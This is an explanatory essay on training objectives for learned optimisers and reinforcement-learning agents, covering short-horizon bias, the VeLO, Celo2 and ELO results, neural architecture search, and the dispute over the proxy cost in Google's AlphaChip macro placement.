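The sum of the losses over a run is the area under the loss curve, so it rewards an optimiser for making progress early. A designer could instead count only the final loss. Rewarding the agent for each fall in the loss has the same effect, because the terms cancel as they do in potential-based shaping:

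(ℓ₀ − ℓ₁) + (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) + … + (ℓ_(T−1) − ℓ_T) = ℓ₀ − ℓ_T

Rewarding low loss instead of falling loss can change which optimiser earns more reward. In an invented example, two optimisers train the same model, and both losses fall in a straight line between step 100 and step 10,000.

| Optimiser | Loss at step 100 | Loss at step 10,000 | Average in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
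| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

B has a much lower final loss. A and B have equal summed losses over this stretch, so A has the lower total if it was also ahead during the first 100 steps.

A learned optimiser trained to minimise the final loss needs the length of the run in advance. VeLO, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, is trained this way, and its users must enter the planned number of steps at the start. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) attribute VeLO's unusual behaviour in the middle of a run to this focus on the final loss. They trained their own optimiser on the average loss over the run, which ranks runs of equal length the same way as the sum.

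Either measure can use training examples or held-out ones, which the model doesn't learn from. If B's loss of 0.1 applied only to training examples and its loss on new ones was 0.6, a user might prefer A. Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, combine held-out data with a sum over steps. They add up the relative changes since the start of a stretch of training:

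sum of (L_k − L₀)/L₀, over k = 1, 2, …, K

If the held-out loss goes from 2.0 to 1.8, then 1.6, then 1.5, the total is −0.1 − 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.55. Dividing by L₀ stops tasks with large losses from dominating.

### Short-horizon bias

Suppose the designer can run the two invented optimisers for only 100 steps. A ends with the lower loss, 0.5 against 0.8, so training selects A, although B's loss would be a quarter of A's by step 10,000. Using the final loss instead of the sum doesn't help, because the run stops before B overtakes A.

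Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) named this problem and explained why it is common in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. The bias appears even without discounting, which can also make an agent short-sighted. It arises when gradients are noisy and the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. Lowering the learning rate, which scales each update, quickly reduces random jitter along the steep directions. The loss drops at once, but progress along the shallow directions almost stops.

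To put invented numbers into their model, suppose one direction is 100 times as steep as another.

| Learning rate | Variance of the jitter in the steep direction | Steps to halve the distance in the shallow direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 138 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 6,931 |

A lower learning rate is clearly better over the next few dozen steps but far worse over several thousand. A good schedule keeps the rate high for most of the run and lowers it near the end.

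Wu and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with 1,000 such directions. A schedule that minimised the loss one step ahead ended with a loss of 63.9 after 250 steps, while one optimised for the loss at step 250 ended at 4.25. A fixed learning rate reached 42.2, so the short-sighted schedule was worse than no schedule. When they removed the noise, the short-sighted and long-sighted schedules were the same.

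Wu and colleagues found the same bias in a small network that classified handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, the training loss was more than a thousand times as high with a schedule tuned on 100-step runs as with one tuned on 20,000-step runs. The difference in classification errors was less drastic, but the network trained with the short-run schedule was still severely undertrained. They had optimised the short-run objective thoroughly, so the problem was the objective rather than the search, and a better search would have made the long-run result worse.

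Li and Malik's first optimiser may have avoided the problem because its gradients had little or no noise. Each of its classification tasks had only 100 examples, and the loss covered all of them at every step.

### Unstable training and overfitting

Longer training runs reduce the bias but make the optimiser harder to train. Many researchers differentiate through the whole run to find how a small change to the optimiser's weights would affect the final loss. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* that this gradient involves a product with one factor for every step. If each step enlarges a small change by 10%, the change grows 2.6-fold over 10 steps and about 14,000-fold over 100, and the resulting gradients are useless for learning.

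The common remedy was to cut the run into short segments and differentiate through each one separately, but this brings back the bias. Metz and colleagues showed this by learning only Adam's learning rate, in runs of 10,000 steps, starting close to the best value. With very short segments, training moved the learning rate away from that value and worsened the results, because the summed gradients from the segments tended to point the wrong way.

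Metz and colleagues instead averaged the objective over small random changes to the optimiser's weights, which smooths out the abrupt jumps. They estimated the gradient of this smoothed objective in two ways and gave more weight to whichever estimate varied less. They also lengthened the segments from 50 to 10,000 steps as training went on. With fixed segments of 10 or 100 steps, the optimisers learned poorly, and with 1,000, the results varied a lot between random seeds.

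The same study compared training loss and held-out loss as objectives for optimisers that learned to train small image classifiers with about 20,000 parameters. The optimiser that learned from training loss reduced that loss faster than existing methods but did poorly on test images. The one that learned from held-out loss reached a lower test loss than Adam, even though the researchers had tried more than 2,000 combinations of settings for Adam. An optimiser can therefore overfit a model to its training data when the optimiser's objective measures only training loss.

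### Longer runs and larger models

Recent learned optimisers work on runs much longer than those they were trained on. Moudgil and colleagues trained Celo2 for 4.5 hours on one graphics processor, using tiny image classifiers and runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. They then used it to train a much larger image model for 50,000 steps. Celo2 reached the final loss of VeLO, an earlier learned optimiser, in about half the steps and also beat a tuned AdamW. It stayed stable on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times as large as its training tasks. VeLO had taken 4,000 processor-months to train and failed on models above 600 million parameters.

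Celo2 learns the direction of its updates, but the user sets their size by choosing a learning rate and a schedule for lowering it. Moudgil and colleagues tried seven rates for each task. Celo, an earlier optimiser from the same group, learned its own schedule and failed on large tasks. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that the bias is in the learning-rate schedule. Celo2's results are good evidence that a learned update direction can carry over to longer runs, but they don't show that a learned schedule can.

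*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) argues that training still favours short runs because every practice run starts from a fresh model. The optimiser keeps relearning the early steps and gets little practice on the later ones, where it is more likely to fail. The paper's method, ELO, saves the model when its loss was lowest, just before progress stalled or reversed, and starts 80% of later practice runs from such saved models. Doing this alone made training unstable, so the optimiser first learns to imitate one of the hand-designed optimisers AdamW or Muon, then gradually switches to minimising the loss.

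The table shows how accurately two image models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, classified new photographs after 50,000 steps with each optimiser. The figures are percentages averaged over three seeds.

| Optimiser | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8 | 74.0 |
| Simple learned optimiser | 65.3 | 32.1 |
| Simple learned optimiser with ELO | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Celo2 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1 | 76.4 |

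ELO made the simple optimiser work where it had been failing, but improved Celo2 only slightly. In a test on a small language model, imitation alone greatly improved results. Restarting from saved points improved them further, and this extra gain grew in the later steps, which is consistent with restarting being helpful on long runs.

On language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, Celo2 with ELO beat both AdamW and Muon. However, Huang and colleagues had chosen the 80% setting using results on the 124-million-parameter model, so ELO's result on that model may look better than it should. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, Muon did best. The researchers acknowledge that their optimisers transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They also found that image models trained with learned optimisers overfitted unless the training images were varied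 more than AdamW required.

Choi and colleagues report the largest increase in run length, from 160 steps in training to 100,000 in use. Their optimiser chooses how to combine averages of past gradients from different periods. On BERT-Tiny, a small language model, it reached a held-out loss of 3.46, compared with 3.81 for Adam. But when its memory covered only the last 63 steps, as in training, the loss was 3.82, so the longer memory accounts for the whole advantage on that model.

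Other features of the comparison favour the learned optimiser. Adam ran with default settings, and it also trained the first and last layers of the language models in the learned optimiser's runs. On a second model, GPT-Tiny, the learned optimiser's lead was only 0.02. In a separate timing test that used the learned optimiser for every layer, each step took 2.3 times as long as with Adam.

### Reinforcement learning and its alternatives

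Few well-known learned optimisers came from reinforcement learning in the usual sense. Li and Malik used it in both of their papers, and Metz and colleagues list a 2017 system by Bello and colleagues, which searched for update rules, as another example. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016) instead differentiated through training runs.

| Optimiser | Training method | Objective |
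|---|---|---|
| Li and Malik, 2016 and 2017 | Reinforcement learning | Loss summed over steps |
| Metz and colleagues | Differentiation combined with evolution strategies | Average training or held-out loss |
| VeLO | Evolution strategies | Final loss |
| Celo2 | Evolution strategies | Average loss |
| ELO | Imitation and evolution strategies | Loss summed over steps, after imitation |

Evolution strategies adjust the optimiser's weights by much the same random search that Mania and colleagues used to train simulated robots, so the line between these strategies and reinforcement learning is partly a matter of naming. Short-horizon bias affects every method in the table because it comes from the objective.

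Metz and colleagues attribute the shift away from reinforcement learning to the fact that methods that observe only the outcome of each run scale poorly as the optimiser gains parameters. A robot's designer may have to use these methods because the simulator often can't supply gradients. But a program can differentiate the training run used to evaluate an optimiser, which provides much more information than the outcome alone.

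### Architecture search

Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to design the networks that optimisers train. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2017) trained one network to write descriptions of others, including details such as the number and size of their layers. A program built and trained each described network, then measured its accuracy on validation images not used in training. That accuracy determined the first network's reward.

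This reward is unusually close to the goal of accuracy on new images. The program trains and tests every candidate network, so the agent can't earn the reward with one that only looks promising. However, each reward requires a full training run.

If the search trains candidates only briefly to save time, it may favour networks that learn quickly over those that end up best, which is another case of short-horizon bias. The search also picks the network with the highest score, and some of that score is luck. Suppose 10,000 networks all have a true accuracy of 95%, and each is tested on a separate set of 5,000 images. The standard error of each score is 0.3 percentage points, so the best-scoring network would appear about 1.2 points better than it is. Researchers can measure this overestimate by testing the winner on new images.

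### The proxy cost in chip placement

Chip designers rarely have a reward this close to the goal. A chip contains large blocks called macros, such as memory arrays, and vast numbers of small logic cells. Designers position the macros first, which limits how well they can place and connect everything else. They care about the finished chip's power consumption, speed and area, but these take too long to calculate for every layout an agent tries.

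In 2021 Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google published a reinforcement learning method for this task in *Nature*. They claimed that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as human experts' layouts on all key measures. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) describes how the published code works. The agent places the macros one at a time on a grid. A separate program then positions clusters of small cells, and the agent receives a single reward equal to the negative of the proxy cost. The proxy cost combines estimates of wire length, component density and congestion (crowding among the wires).

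A common way to estimate wire length is to draw the smallest rectangle around the points that a wire must connect, and add its width and height. For points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. *DiversePlace* (2026) explains that placement agents commonly learn from this estimate because calculating the true wire length and running the final checks take too much computation to do during training.

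The estimate is informative because signals take longer to travel along longer wires, and charging those wires uses more energy. But speed depends on the slowest path, while the estimate is a total. For example, a chip might have 100 wires, one of which limits its speed.

| Layout | Length of the other 99 wires | Length of the critical wire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 mm each | 3 mm | 102 mm |
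| 2 | 1.05 mm each | 1 mm | 105 mm |

Layout 1 has the lower total wire length, but its critical wire is three times as long, so the chip may have to run more slowly. A layout with less total wire can also use more power, because a wire that switches constantly uses more energy than one of the same length that rarely switches.

Researchers differ on how strong this link is. *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025) says that the wire-length estimate correlates tightly with timing and power. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) calls the effect of wire length and other placement factors on the final measures an open problem. Both could be right, because a careless layout will usually be worse on every measure, while two good layouts may differ mainly in details that the estimate ignores. A strong optimiser mostly compares good layouts, where the estimate is least reliable.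 The 2026 paper favours learning a reward from human experts' layouts, though learned rewards can also fail on designs unlike those examples.

### The replication and the reply

Cheng and colleagues published their first replication in 2023, and the updated version covers events up to November 2025. They compared Google's method with simulated annealing, an older technique that makes random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Both methods minimised the same proxy cost, so comparing their results on it shows how well each one searches. To check the proxy itself, Cheng and colleagues completed the layouts with commercial software and measured their power, timing and area, which they call the "true reward".

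Researchers couldn't fully check the reward using Google's public code, because the programs that calculated the proxy cost and placed the small cells were closed-source. Cheng and colleagues reconstructed both programs from their behaviour.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the 2023 study hadn't run their method as described in *Nature*. Cheng and colleagues then repeated and extended their experiments.

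| Objection from Goldie and colleagues | What it concerns | Change or answer from Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had no earlier practice on other chips | Training effort | Started from the pre-trained model Google released in 2024, and also trained from scratch |
| 20 times fewer programs collecting experience | Training effort | Raised the number from 26 to 256, compared with 512 in *Nature* |
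| Half as many graphics processors | Training effort | Kept eight, with the batch size used in *Nature* |
| Training stopped too early | Training effort | Doubled the suggested number of rounds and repeated failed runs on the largest designs |
| The test chips were outdated | Test cases | Added designs in modern 7-nanometre technology |

Most of these objections are about whether the agent had enough training, and none concerns the reward. The question about training is fair because the amount of training can strongly affect a comparison. Cheng and colleagues also cite a statement in Google's 2022 documentation that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than those in the paper.

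In a separate dispute over baselines, a 2022 study inside Google claimed that simulated annealing, properly implemented, outperformed the *Nature* method. Cheng and colleagues have since improved their implementation of annealing, which now achieves up to 26% lower proxy cost than their 2023 version in the same time, with a quarter of the computing resources. This suggests that a weak version of annealing could make a new method look better than it is, as a badly tuned PPO did in Henderson and colleagues' tests.

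Cheng and colleagues conclude that simulated annealing and human experts still produce better results than the latest version of Google's method, now called AlphaChip, and that annealing needs far less computation. This is stronger evidence than the 2023 study because it addresses most of the objections about training. But they wanted to test the original claim, so they left out an option in the current code that uses another placement program to position the small cells. Their results don't show how well AlphaChip performs with that option.

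Goldie and colleagues point out that Alphabet has used AlphaChip in its own chips and that other chipmakers have built on it. This is evidence that the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but it doesn't show that another method would have done worse. Cheng and colleagues report that, as of November 2025, the data and code behind the *Nature* results were still not fully available, so outsiders couldn't repeat the original comparison.
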